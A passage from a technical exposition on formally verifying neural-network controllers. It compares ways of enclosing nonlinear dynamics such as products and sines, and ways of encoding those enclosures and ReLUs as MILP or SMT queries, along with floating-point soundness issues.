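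$$\min\{st,\,(1-s)(1-t)\} \le \sqrt{s(1-s)}\sqrt{t(1-t)} \le \tfrac14 ,$$

and the centre of the box attains the limit. The largest gap is therefore $\Delta x\Delta y/4$. The same calculation for the upper planes gives the same gap, also at the centre.

At the unicycle's first step, the speed has a range of 0.01 and the cosine a range of about 0.0086, so the four planes bound the product to within 0.00002. On the test box the gap is 0.25. The cosine's error also loosens the enclosure, because the solver multiplies $v$ by an auxiliary variable $w$ that is only known to lie between the cosine's bounds. OVERT's two-segment lower bound is 0.159 too low at a heading of 2.571, and a speed of 2 doubles this, so the lower bound on $v\cos\theta$ is about 0.32 too low there, the worst case on the test box. The largest errors from the planes and the cosine bounds do not add together, because the planes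 are loosest at the centre of the box and exact at the corner where the cosine's error has the most effect.

The two lower planes give the tightest convex lower bound. They equal the product at the corners and form two triangles between them, and any convex function that stays below the product at the corners also stays below these triangles. A tighter bound therefore requires dividing the box. Cutting the range of $x$ into $k$ equal parts and using the planes for each part separately reduces the gap to $\Delta x\Delta y/(4k)$, and cutting the range of $y$ into $m$ equal parts as well reduces it to $\Delta x\Delta y/(4km)$. A sixteenfold reduction takes 16 parts of one factor or 4 parts of each. Cutting both is easier for a solver that selects the parts separately, because it has 8 alternatives to represent instead of 16. For the unicycle, though, cutting only the speed $v$ has the advantage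 that one partition also tightens the product $v\sin\theta$ in the other position coordinate.

Another method uses the quarter-square identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

In the quarter-square identity $xy = (p^2 - q^2)/4$, the sum $p = x+y$ and the difference $q = x-y$ are linear, so only the two squares are curved. Unlike logarithms, squares accept negative numbers, and their curvature is the same everywhere, so evenly spaced breakpoints are optimal. If each factor has a range of width 1, then $p$ and $q$ have ranges of width 2. With $n$ segments, a chord or a freely placed tangent differs from the square by at most $1/n^2$. An upper bound on $xy$ combines the upper bound on $p^2$ with the lower bound on $q^2$, so its largest gap is $(1/n^2 + 1/n^2)/4 = 1/(2n^2)$. McCormick planes halve this gap when both factors are cut into $n$ parts. However, with quarter squares, a verifier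 that already encloses one-variable functions needs no new machinery for products. OVERT's list of functions includes powers, so its rewriting step could use this identity in place of the logarithms.

### Storing bounds on a grid

Rewriting describes $v\cos\theta$ only implicitly, through a chain of auxiliary variables. OvertPoly, the algorithm of Akinwande and colleagues, instead builds an explicit enclosure of the term over the plane of $v$ and $\theta$. It stores the enclosure as a bounding set, a grid of points $P$ with a lower value $L(p)$ and an upper value $U(p)$ at each point $p$. To bound the term between grid points, it divides the grid into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and interpolates both values linearly on each. The polyhedral enclosure is the union, over all simplices, of the solid pieces between the lower and upper interpolated values.

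The cutting has to be a Delaunay triangulation, in which no grid point lies inside the circle through a triangle's corners, or inside the corresponding sphere in higher dimensions. On a grid, this forces every simplex to stay within one cell. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett prove this in *Closing the Loop* (2026). Because the sphere contains no grid points, the simplex's corners are the grid points nearest to its centre. Squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the nearest points can be found one coordinate at a time, with one or two nearest values in each. A simplex in $n$ dimensions has $n+1$ corners that do not all lie in one hyperplane, and the nearest points include such a set only if every coordinate has two nearest values. The centre of the sphere is then the centre of a cell, and all the corners of the simplex are corners of that cell.

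A rectangle's four corners lie on one circle, so both of its diagonals give a valid Delaunay triangulation. Akinwande and colleagues say that a bounding set encloses a function only if the bounds hold for every Delaunay triangulation. On the test box, exact corner values fail this condition. Let $w = \cos\theta$, and suppose the stored upper and lower values of $vw$ are both exact at the corners, which gives −1 at $(v,w) = (1,-1)$, 0 at $(1,0)$, −2 at $(2,-1)$ and 0 at $(2,0)$. The true value at the centre is −0.75. Interpolating along the diagonal from $(1,-1)$ to $(2,0)$ gives −0.5 there, which is a valid upper bound, but interpolating along the other diagonal gives −1, which is too low. The lower bound needs that other diagonal, so neither triangulation works for both bounds.

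The strict condition also keeps the enclosure valid in later steps, when combining two enclosures adds points to their grids and creates new triangles that may run along the other diagonal. In each cell, a function that lies below the upper surfaces for both diagonals lies below the lower of the two, which is convex. Each new point gets an interpolated value on or above this convex surface, so a flat triangle between such points can't go below it and still bounds the function from above.

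OvertPoly encloses $v\cos\theta$ recursively by splitting the expression at its outermost operation, enclosing each operand, and combining the results. It takes the bounds of one-variable functions from OVERT and uses the breakpoints of the lower and upper bounds as grid points. For the cosine on the test box, the grid points are the headings 1.571, 2.452, 2.571 and 3.142, where the lower and upper values are (0, 0), (−0.881, −0.771), (−1, −0.811) and (−1, −1).

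*Lifting* turns an enclosure in one variable into an enclosure in several. For the cosine, it copies each grid point to $v = 1$ and $v = 2$ and keeps the stored values, because the cosine does not depend on the speed. For the speed, it copies the grid points along the heading in the same way. *Interpolation* then adds the grid points missing from either enclosure, taking their values from the existing simplices, so that both operands share one grid. Here it adds the two interior headings to the enclosure of the speed.

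Sums and differences can be enclosed using only the stored values. The lower value of a sum is the sum of the lower values, and the lower value of $f - g$ is the lower value of $f$ minus the upper value of $g$. Because the surfaces are linear on each simplex, the result is also valid between the grid points.

Multiplication is harder because a product of two linear functions is curved. For each cell, OvertPoly takes the minimum of each factor's lower bound and the maximum of its upper bound. It multiplies the two resulting intervals by taking the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. A grid point usually belongs to several cells, so it gets the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound among them. Every simplex lies inside one cell, and the bounds at its corners hold on that whole cell, so the interpolated surface is valid for any triangulation. Division works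 the same way, provided the enclosure of the denominator excludes zero.

On the test box the rule gives loose bounds. In the first cell, with headings from 1.571 to 2.452, the cosine's bounds are −0.881 and 0, so the product lies between −1.762 and 0. In the next cell the product lies between −2 and −0.771. The grid points at heading 2.452 touch both cells, so they get a lower value of −2 and an upper value of 0. At a speed of 2 the true product there is −1.542, so the upper value is 1.542 too high. Adding headings alone does not solve the problem. Even with infinitely many, the upper bound at every speed would be the value for the lowest speed, $1\cdot\cos\theta$, which is 1 too high at $v = 2$ and $\theta = \pi$. The grid needs more speeds too, although the term is linear in the speed.

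The next table gives the largest gap for the product $vw$ on the test box, without including the cosine's own bounds, for the stated number of parts per factor or segments per square.

| Parts or segments | McCormick planes on each part | Quarter squares | Interval product on each grid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 1.250 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.688 |
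| 8 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.359 |

Doubling the number of parts divides the first two gaps by four but only roughly halves the third. This loss is not inherent to bounding sets. If the stored upper values were the exact corner values plus a quarter of the cell's $\Delta v\,\Delta w$, both diagonals would be safe and the gap would be at most half of $\Delta v\,\Delta w$. On the undivided test box, that limit is 0.5, compared with the current gap of 2.

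Akinwande and colleagues reduce the loss by adding the McCormick planes wherever the composition produces a product of two variables. Over five steps of the unicycle, this made the computed set of reachable states 56 percent smaller by volume and raised the computing time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds. The improvement is smaller than one might expect from the table, partly because the update multiplies the gap by 0.2 and adds it to a position that is uncertain by 0.05 from the start. Over the whole test box, the interval rule and the planes both give the correct range, −2 to 0, so the planes don't help with a query about only how far the car can get in one step. They help when a query spans several steps and the solver must track which speeds and headings go with which displacement.

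### A fitted model with a certified error

If an approximation $p$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ from $f$, then $p - \varepsilon$ and $p + \varepsilon$ enclose $f$. The approximation can be a small ReLU network, because a solver that handles the controller can handle this network too.

Two ReLUs are enough for a useful model of the product. On the test box let $s = v - 1$ and $t = w + 1$, so that both run from 0 to 1 and $vw = st - s + t - 1$. Only $st$ is curved. The average of its lower and upper McCormick surfaces is

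$$N(s,t) = \tfrac12\left[s + \max(s+t-1,\,0) - \max(s-t,\,0)\right].$$

In the triangle where $s \le t$ and $s + t \le 1$, the error $st - N$ equals $s(t - \tfrac12)$, which is at most $\tfrac1{16}$ in absolute value. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other three triangles. So $N - \tfrac1{16}$ and $N + \tfrac1{16}$ enclose the product, and both stay within $\tfrac18$ of it, half the maximum distance for the undivided McCormick envelope.

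For a whole plant, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, train such a network instead of working it out by hand, and then prove its error bound. They fit the network to the plant's dynamics at sampled states and set a target error somewhat above the largest error on the samples. An SMT solver then searches the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds the target. If it finds one, they add that state and others near it to the samples and train again. If it proves there is none, the network plus a disturbance no larger than the target error contains every behaviour of the plant. Their theorem is about continuous time, where the network models the plant's rates of change. The plant networks of Dutta and colleagues have no such proven error bound.

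Abate and colleagues avoid grids because the number of regions in a rectangular mesh grows exponentially as the mesh gets finer, and the tools they use afterwards rarely cope with more than about a hundred regions. A trained network can put its regions where the dynamics bend most. The method also makes no assumption about slopes, whereas Akinwande and colleagues require the update functions to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their steepness has a limit. A square root violates this requirement at zero, where OVERT's rule for region ends would also call for a vertical tangent. Abate and colleagues verified models without Lipschitz continuity that Flow\*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, could not handle.

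Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, extend the idea to discrete time and replace the most computationally demanding step, the search with a nonlinear SMT solver. They divide the domain into boxes and, on each box, replace the plant with its tangent plane at the centre and a proven range for the remainder. An existing network verifier can then check whether a ReLU network stays close to a linear function. They split a box if the remainder's range is wider than the target error, or if the verifier returns a violation that disappears when they evaluate the real plant at that state. They report that the method handles systems with up to seven dimensions.

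For $v\cos\theta$ on a box with half-widths $\delta_v$ and $\delta_\theta$, the remainder is at most

$$\delta_v\,\delta_\theta\,\max|\sin\theta| + \tfrac12\,\delta_\theta^2\,\max|v\cos\theta| .$$

The first part comes from multiplying two variables. For a small box it matches the McCormick gap, because $\delta_v\delta_\theta = \Delta v\,\Delta\theta/4$ and $\Delta\theta\,|\sin\theta|$ is about the range of the cosine. The second part comes from the curvature of the cosine. The total is about 0.00003 at the unicycle's first step and 1.01 on the test box. If the target error is 0.01, the remainder rule alone may cut the test box into as many as 256 pieces. This work happens once, before the safety query, which contains only the finished network.

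The verifier trains one network for the whole region of interest, so the simplest form of the method has the same error bound everywhere, even at the unicycle's first step, where the four planes would have almost no error. Mathiesen and colleagues note that the bound could vary from box to box. The proof covers only states inside the region, so the verifier must also show that the plant stays there. *Neural Abstractions* uses only ReLU networks, while *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) also considers piecewise-constant and smooth networks. Piecewise-constant networks still suit a MILP, but smooth ones would bring back the kind of curved function that the enclosure is meant to remove.

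### Independent errors and growing grids

In one step, the unicycle's two position coordinates change by $0.2\,v\cos\theta$ and $0.2\,v\sin\theta$, so it moves exactly $0.2\,v$ whatever its heading. A verifier that encloses the two terms separately loses this constraint. At a heading of 2.571, OVERT's two-segment bounds let the auxiliary variable for the cosine fall to −1 (the true value is −0.841) and the one for the sine rise to 0.571 (the true value is 0.540). If both variables take these values, the unicycle moves $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.571^2} \approx 1.15$ times as far as its speed allows. More segments reduce the excess. A verifier could also add linear constraints that hold for every heading, such as $\sin\theta - \cos\theta \le \sqrt2$, which rules out this pair of values because 1.571 is greater than 1.414.

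Rewriting preserves more of the dependencies between variables than composition on a grid does. In the rewritten equations, the same variable $\theta$ appears in the bounds on the sine and on the cosine, so the solver must use the same heading for both. Only the errors within the bounds are independent. By contrast, the interval product on a grid cell pairs the lowest speed in the cell with the highest cosine, even where no single state has both.

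*Closing the Loop* directly compares two ways of enclosing the products in the unicycle model, using linear relaxations of the enclosures instead of a MILP. Enclosing $v\cos\theta$ and $v\sin\theta$ whole took 12.4 seconds and gave a reachable set with a volume of $4.07\times10^{-6}$ at step 15. Splitting each term into its basic functions and bounding these separately gave a volume of $1.23\times10^{-6}$, which is 3.3 times smaller, but took 88.3 seconds, about seven times longer. All versions had the same number of optimisation steps and none subdivided its domain, so the difference comes from the relaxations.

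With more variables, the grid becomes the larger encoding. Rewriting a product of six variables takes five products of two, each of which adds two logarithms and an exponential, so the number of curves grows in proportion to the number of factors. A grid over six variables with four points on each axis has 4,096 points and 729 cells. The standard way of cutting an $n$-dimensional box into simplices produces $n!$ of them, which is 720 per cell here and 524,880 in total. The grid only has to cover the variables that occur in the term, so the unicycle needs two-dimensional grids despite its four state variables. In the cruise-control benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, each update function depends on at most three of the six variables.

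This workaround isn't available for their aircraft attitude benchmark, because its equations multiply variables across a six-dimensional state. When they put 20 time steps into one query, OvertPoly's reachable sets were several orders of magnitude larger than those of OVERTVerify, the verifier built on OVERT's rewriting. But OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit at three steps, while OvertPoly stayed within it at 20.

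## How does an enclosure become a MILP or SMT query?

A bound with one segment is a linear inequality, so a solver can use it directly. With several segments, the solver also has to determine which one applies at a given angle. A MILP encodes that choice with 0–1 variables, while an SMT solver goes through the cases. Each ReLU in a neural network also has two linear pieces, so enclosures can reuse the constraints developed for network verification.

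### The constraints for a ReLU

Suppose a neuron computes $y = \max(x, 0)$ and the verifier knows that $l \le x \le u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the neuron with one 0–1 variable $a$ and four inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a).$$

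The first two inequalities hold for every ReLU, whose output is never negative and never less than its input. If $a = 1$, the last inequality becomes $y \le x$, so $y = x$, and $y \ge 0$ then requires $x \ge 0$. The third becomes $y \le u$, which already holds because $x \le u$. If $a = 0$, the third inequality forces $y = 0$, and $y \ge x$ then requires $x \le 0$. The last becomes $y \le x - l$, which already holds because $x \ge l$. The bounds $l$ and $u$ thus make the inequality for the other case redundant.

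MILP solvers search by branch and bound. The solver first lets every 0–1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If this relaxed problem already rules out a violation, the search ends. Otherwise the solver picks a variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and repeats the process on each copy. Tighter bounds speed up the search by keeping the relaxed problems closer to the original.

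For a single ReLU, eliminating $a$ from the relaxed constraints gives the upper line

$$y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

At $x = 0$ the ReLU's output is 0, but the line allows values up to $-lu/(u-l)$, which is about 0.09 when $l = -0.1$ and $u = 1$. Several earlier verifiers replaced both bounds with one constant $M$, the larger of $-l$ and $u$. Here $M = 1$, and the relaxed neuron could output as much as 0.5 at $x = 0$.

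A neuron is stable if $u \le 0$, in which case its output is always 0, or if $l \ge 0$, in which case its output is always $x$. Stable neurons need no 0–1 variable. Akinwande and colleagues tested two bounding methods on TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. With their standard bounds, 126 of the controller's 300 neurons needed a 0–1 variable. A tighter method reduced this to 53, but the running time fell by only 13 percent.

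To describe a whole network, the verifier uses the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, prove that if two functions have exact MILP descriptions, so does their composition. They also point out that, although the combined description is exact, relaxing its 0–1 variables gives a looser set than the tightest convex relaxation of the network.

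### Writing a bound as a sum of hats

OVERT turns each bound into a single formula that contains only minima and maxima. Let the bound have corners $(x_0, y_0), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. For each interior corner, Sidrane and colleagues define a hat function that equals 1 at that corner, falls in a straight line to 0 at the two neighbouring corners, and stays at 0 beyond them:

$$\beta_i(x) = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(\frac{x - x_{i-1}}{x_i - x_{i-1}},\ \frac{x_{i+1} - x}{x_{i+1} - x_i}\right)\right).$$

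The hats at the two ends have only one sloping side, so they need a maximum but no minimum. The bound is the sum of all the hats, each multiplied by the height of its corner:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} y_i\,\beta_i(x).$$

The lower bound for the sine on $[0, \pi/2]$, for example, has corners at heights 0, 0.771 and 1. At an angle of 0.5, the first hat equals 0.432, the middle one 0.568 and the last one 0. The sum of the corner heights weighted by these values is $0.771 \times 0.568 = 0.438$, the height of the first secant at that angle.

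A maximum of two quantities takes one 0–1 variable. If $p$ lies in $[l_p, u_p]$ and $q$ in $[l_q, u_q]$, the constraints for $z = \max(p,q)$ are

$$z \ge p, \quad z \ge q, \quad z \le p + (1-a)(u_q - l_p), \quad z \le q + a\,(u_p - l_q),$$

and $\min(p,q)$ is $-\max(-p,-q)$. Sidrane and colleagues already have the ranges they need for this, because building the enclosure involves computing a range for every variable. A bound with $n$ segments has $n-1$ interior hats, which need two 0–1 variables each, and two end hats, which need one each. The total is $2(n-1) + 2 = 2n$.

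If the pendulum's angle can lie anywhere between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ and OVERT uses two segments per region, each bound has four segments and eight 0–1 variables, so the enclosure needs 16 variables. If all 25 sines had this domain, they would add 400 variables to the query, compared with at most 1,250 for the neurons. Sines whose domains don't include 0 need fewer.

Hat functions let one routine translate both the dynamics and the controller into the MILP, because any piecewise-linear function can be written with maxima and minima, as Sidrane notes in *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) replaces OVERT's original translation code with a general library for maxima, ReLUs and absolute values. The library computes the range of each argument by solving relaxed versions of the problem.

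The disadvantage appears when the solver relaxes the 0–1 variables. The hats at any angle add up to 1, but the relaxed constraints don't enforce this, since each minimum and maximum has its own variable. In the example above, the lower bound at 0.881 is 0.771. With $a$ set to about 0.44 in the constraints for the middle hat, that hat can take the value 0 there. The last hat is also 0, so the relaxed bound allows the sine's stand-in variable $v$ to be as low as 0. A single chord from $(0,0)$ to $(\pi/2, 1)$ would have required at least 0.561. The solver can recover the difference by branching or adding its own constraints, but it starts with a looser bound than if OVERT had used no interior breakpoint.

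### Weights on the corners

The convex-combination encoding avoids this by making the weights themselves the variables. It gives each corner a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$, requires the weights to add up to 1, and sets

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad g = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i .$$

These equations allow any weighted average of the corners, including an average of the first and last that skips the corner between them. The encoding therefore also requires that at most two weights are nonzero and that these belong to neighbouring corners, a condition called a special ordered set of type 2 (SOS2). A MILP can express it with one 0–1 variable $b_i$ per segment, exactly one of which equals 1. The constraint $\lambda_i \le b_i + b_{i+1}$ then allows a corner to have weight only if one of its adjoining segments is active. This takes $n$ variables instead of $2n$, and the relaxed problem is never looser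 than the chord, because averages of the corners cannot fall below it.

The two bounds of an enclosure are functions of the same variable, so they can share one set of weights. *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions* (Lyu, Hicks and Huchette, 2023) merges the breakpoints of both bounds and stores a lower and an upper value at each. For the sine on $[0,\pi/2]$, the merged breakpoints are 0, 0.881, 1 and $\pi/2$. The active segment and the weights then determine both bounds. In the paper's experiments, using one set of weights for several functions was up to six times faster than using separate sets.

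Vielma and Nemhauser showed in 2011 that the number of 0–1 variables can be reduced to the logarithm of the number of segments. With four segments, two variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ are enough. The segments get the codes 00, 01, 11 and 10 in order, and four inequalities connect the codes to the weights:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda_3 + \lambda_4 &\le z_1, & \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 &\le 1 - z_1,\\
\lambda_2 &\le z_2, & \lambda_0 + \lambda_4 &\le 1 - z_2 .
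\end{aligned}
$$

For example, if $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1$, the first inequality forces $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ to zero and the last forces $\lambda_0$ to zero. Only $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights on the two ends of the second segment, can then be nonzero.

The codes are in Gray code order, so neighbouring codes differ in only one digit. In the ordinary binary order 00, 01, 10, 11, the codes of the second and third segments would differ in both digits. The corner those segments share would then be compatible with either value of each digit, so no inequality could remove it. The code 00 would allow weight on corners 0, 1 and 2 together, and the solver could put weight on 0 and 2 but none on 1.

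With a logarithmic formulation, 16 segments need four 0–1 variables and 1,000 segments need ten. *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions* (2017) reports that these formulations perform extremely well in practice, and credits much of this to their strong relaxations and small size.

### Tangents need no 0–1 variables

Merging the breakpoints still makes the solver choose between tangents, which is unnecessary. On $[0, \pi/2]$ the sine's two upper tangents, $v \le \theta$ and $v \le 1$, can go in together as plain linear constraints, and so can tangents below a convex function. Only the choice between the two secants needs a 0–1 variable, here called $b$:

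$$
\begin{aligned}
v &\ge 0.876\,\theta - 0.376\,(1-b),\\
v &\ge 0.479 + 0.332\,\theta - 0.479\,b .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first secant applies when $b = 1$ and the second when $b = 0$. The constants are the largest amounts by which each secant exceeds the other on the interval, so the inactive constraint never excludes a permitted value. When the solver relaxes $b$, the two inequalities allow exactly the points above the chord. The enclosure needs one 0–1 variable, while the hat formula would need eight.

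More generally, if the lower bound is convex and the upper bound concave, the enclosure is convex and needs no 0–1 variables. Lyu and colleagues note that an optimisation problem with such a constraint can stay a linear program. This covers the pendulum's first step, which has one line on each side, and the four McCormick planes around a product.

Across an inflection point, a tangent may not bound the function everywhere. For example, a tangent above the concave half of the sine can cut through the convex half. The verifier can then divide the enclosure into convex pieces by cutting it at the secants' breakpoints and where the curvature changes sign. Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, this gives four pieces, with cuts at −0.881, 0 and 0.881. The tangents' breakpoints, at −1 and 1, require no cuts. The table counts the 0–1 variables for this enclosure, with two segments per region on each side.

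| Encoding | One variable per segment or piece | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Hat functions | 16 in total (two per segment) | – |
| Separate weights for each bound | 8 | 4 |
| Shared weights on merged breakpoints | 6 | 3 |
| Convex pieces | 4 | 2 |

Over 25 steps, the difference is 400 variables versus 50. Lyu and colleagues find that encoding the convex pieces directly can be up to four times faster than the fastest existing formulations that model both bounds together. Their test problems come from robot kinematics and marketing and contain no neural network, so the gain could be much smaller in a closed-loop query, which also has to encode the controller's ReLUs.

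### Encoding a triangulated enclosure

OvertPoly's enclosures cover several variables, so the solver has to choose a simplex instead of a segment. Akinwande and colleagues extend the convex-combination encoding to do this. Each grid point has one weight, each simplex has one 0–1 variable, and a point can have weight only if it is a corner of the active simplex. The weights determine the position and both bounds:

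$$x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,p_j, \qquad \sum_j \lambda_j\,L(p_j) \ \le\ y\ \le\ \sum_j \lambda_j\,U(p_j).$$

For $v\cos\theta$ on the test box, the grid has four headings and two speeds, which gives eight weights and six triangles, so OvertPoly's encoding uses six 0–1 variables. OVERT's rewriting needs four one-variable enclosures for the same term, and with two segments per bound the hat formula gives 32 variables. This comparison overstates OvertPoly's advantage, because the interval rule makes its bounds much looser on this grid, but its encoding also avoids the chain of auxiliary variables.

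The saving disappears as the number of variables in a term grows. The six-variable grid with four points on each axis has 524,880 simplices and needs a 0–1 variable for each. Akinwande and colleagues also offer a logarithmic version, which gives each simplex a binary code and would reduce the count to 20. But each simplex then needs its own copy of the weights at its corners, so this grid would have about 3.7 million continuous variables instead of 4,096. (One line of the printed encoding uses the upper values for both bounds. This must be a misprint, because it would give the enclosure no thickness.) On their benchmarks, which have far smaller grids, the logarithmic version reduced the solving time for TORA from 520 to 354 seconds and for the unicycle from 1,949 to 1,634. They conclude that the number of 0–1 variables is not the main reason for the long solving times.

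Choosing only a grid cell and allowing any weights on its corners would also shrink the encoding. This would be sound because it permits every point that a triangulation permits. The six-dimensional example would need 729 binary variables, or ten in logarithmic form, but the bounds inside each cell would be looser.

According to *Embedding Formulations and Complexity for Unions of Polyhedra* (2015), the two-dimensional version of the Vielma–Nemhauser encoding, which shares weights between triangles, is very fast but works only for very specific piecewise-linear functions. Giving every simplex its own weights, as OvertPoly does, works for any triangulation.

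### Splitting cases on demand

An SMT solver can take the two cases of each ReLU directly, joined by "or", as in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). Checking every combination for the smaller pendulum controller would mean $2^{50}$ cases, about $10^{15}$, for a single time step. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, presents the MILP encoding as a way to deal with this many branches. A MILP solver has just as many branches in the worst case, but its relaxation often lets it discard many of them at once.

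Reluplex avoids most splits by postponing them, because it often finds a solution or a contradiction before they are needed. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that adjusts a trial assignment of the variables until all the constraints hold. Reluplex initially treats the input and output of a ReLU as separate variables. Once the linear constraints hold, it looks for a ReLU that the assignment violates, such as one with input 0.3 and output 0. It repairs the pair by changing the output to 0.3 or the input to 0, then restores any linear constraints this breaks. If the same ReLU keeps needing repairs, the solver splits it into its two cases and examines each in turn. Tighter bounds on the variables may also show that only one case is possible, which makes the split unnecessary.

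Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, applies the same approach to other piecewise-linear constraints, including maxima and absolute values. Reluplex itself can handle a hat if the verifier rewrites it, since $\min(p,q) = p - \max(p-q, 0)$ and therefore

$$\max\left(0, \min(p,q)\right) = \max\left(0,\ p - \max(p-q,\,0)\right).$$

Each interior hat function becomes two ReLUs, so enclosing the sine adds a few neurons to the network. On an interval where the tangents are valid bounds, they can again be encoded directly as linear constraints.

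Sidrane and colleagues built their first prototype on Reluplex but found the MILP version faster, though they give no times or reasons. Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier was also faster than Reluplex, by two to three orders of magnitude, on a different task, finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier err. Neither comparison includes Marabou, so both are weak evidence of how a current solver of this type would perform on enclosure queries.

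### Keeping the sine in the query

OVERT fixes its enclosure before the solver starts, so it may place segments at angles that don't affect the result. Incremental linearisation, which Cimatti, Griggio, Irfan and colleagues developed for SMT solvers, adds segments only where they are needed during the search.

The solver first replaces $\sin\theta$ with a variable $v$ that is almost unconstrained. It finds values of $\theta$ and $v$ that satisfy the linear constraints and then compares $v$ with $\sin\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ lies between 1 and 1.2 and the solver finds $\theta = 1.1$ and $v = 0.95$. Since $\sin 1.1 \approx 0.891$, $v$ is too high, so the solver adds the tangent to the sine curve at 1.1 as an upper bound on $v$. This rules out these values and all others above the tangent.

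If the next proposal is $v = 0.5$, which is too low, the method adds the secant from 1 to 1.2, so $v$ must be at least 0.887 at $\theta = 1.1$. A third proposal, $v = 0.889$, satisfies this bound but is still below the sine, so the method splits the interval at 1.1 and adds two shorter secants, each applying only on its own half. As in the MILP, the tangents hold throughout a region where the curve bends one way, while the secants require case distinctions. The method handles products similarly, using tangent planes.

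If the linear constraints become contradictory, the original problem has no solution either, because the sine satisfies every added constraint. Sidrane and colleagues point out that tools of this kind would be intractably slow on neural feedback systems, because they would expand each ReLU in the controller into a disjunction at the outset, creating too many cases. A verifier could combine lazily added segments with a solver that splits ReLUs lazily, but OVERT does not.

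dReal, the solver that failed to finish the pendulum query in 12 hours, works on the nonlinear functions themselves. It keeps an interval for every variable and uses each constraint to shrink the intervals. From $1 \le \theta \le 1.2$, for instance, it concludes that the sine lies between 0.841 and 0.933. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the search space contains no solution. When the intervals stop shrinking, dReal cuts one of them in half and continues with both parts.

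Because this process could go on forever, the user sets a tolerance $\delta$. dReal either proves that the constraints have no solution, or reports that a version of them loosened by $\delta$ may have one. The proof applies to the original sine and needs no enclosure. The report can be a false alarm, like a spurious counterexample from an enclosure.

This approach loses precision because intervals do not capture how variables depend on one another. If $x$ and $y$ are equal and both lie between 1 and 1.2, interval arithmetic bounds $x - y$ between −0.2 and 0.2, although the difference is always 0. A neural network adds and subtracts many quantities that depend on the same few inputs, so dReal must split the intervals many times to get useful bounds.

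### What rounding leaves open

The enclosure and the ReLU constraints are mathematically sound, but most MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can make their results wrong. *OVERTVerify.jl*, a package from SISL, the Stanford laboratory behind OVERT, uses the open-source solver GLPK by default and recommends the commercial solver Gurobi, which Sidrane and colleagues used in their experiments. Both solvers use floating-point arithmetic.

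To find the lowest angle the pendulum can reach at some step, the solver minimises $\theta$ subject to all the constraints. As it searches, it tracks the lowest angle found so far and the dual bound, a value it has shown no angle can fall below. It stops when the two are close enough, for example at −0.2100 and −0.2102. The true minimum may lie between them, so only the dual bound, −0.2102, is a safe limit for the reachable set. Sidrane and colleagues therefore always use the dual bound, and they report that the difference is small in practice. If a time limit stops the solver early, the dual bound is still valid but may be much looser.

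However, the solver computes the dual bound in floating-point arithmetic. Using this bound accounts for an unfinished search, but not for rounding errors in the linear programs from which the solver derives it. Sidrane and colleagues say that using it ensures soundness in finite precision, which is too strong unless a separate calculation also limits those errors.

Solvers also allow small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi lets a linear constraint be violated by up to $10^{-6}$ and treats a value within $10^{-5}$ of a whole number as whole. A neuron with $u = 100$ and $a = 10^{-5}$ would therefore count as switched off but could still output 0.001. With a loose bound of one million, it could output 10. Tight bounds on each neuron therefore reduce numerical errors as well as solving time.

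By itself, this tolerance can cause false alarms but does not hide a real violation, because it only adds candidate violations to those the exact constraints allow. A wrong "safe" verdict can arise if rounding errors make the solver discard a branch that contains a real trajectory. OVERT's margin $\varepsilon$ helps a little, because it leaves slack between a real trajectory and the sine's bounds. The equations for the network and the state update have no such slack.

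This matters most when OVERT checks only whether a violation exists. Such a query has no quantity to minimise, so if there is no violation the solver returns only "infeasible", with no dual bound to compare against the limit. A more cautious verifier could instead minimise the angle and accept the controller only if the dual bound exceeds −0.2167 by more than the expected numerical error. The search could stop as soon as the bound passed that threshold, but it might still take longer, since Sidrane and colleagues find that feasibility queries usually take less computation.

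Exact arithmetic removes the problem but takes more computation. Some SMT solvers for linear constraints and some MILP solvers calculate with fractions. Reluplex and Marabou use floating-point arithmetic for speed, although Marabou can produce proofs of some "no solution" answers for a separate program to check.

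## How many segments are worth using?

In OVERT the user chooses $n$, the number of segments in each region where the curve bends only one way. A larger $n$ narrows the enclosure and so reduces spurious counterexamples, but it also gives the solver more cases to check. A short formula describes how much the enclosure narrows, but the added solving time is harder to predict because it also depends on the controller, the plant and the encoding.

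### The gap shrinks with the square of the segment count

Take a piece of the domain from $a$ to $b$, with width $h = b - a$, and suppose that $|f''|$ is at most $M$ there. The secant $s$ through the two ends of the curve satisfies

$$f(x) - s(x) = -\tfrac12 f''(z)\,(x-a)(b-x)$$

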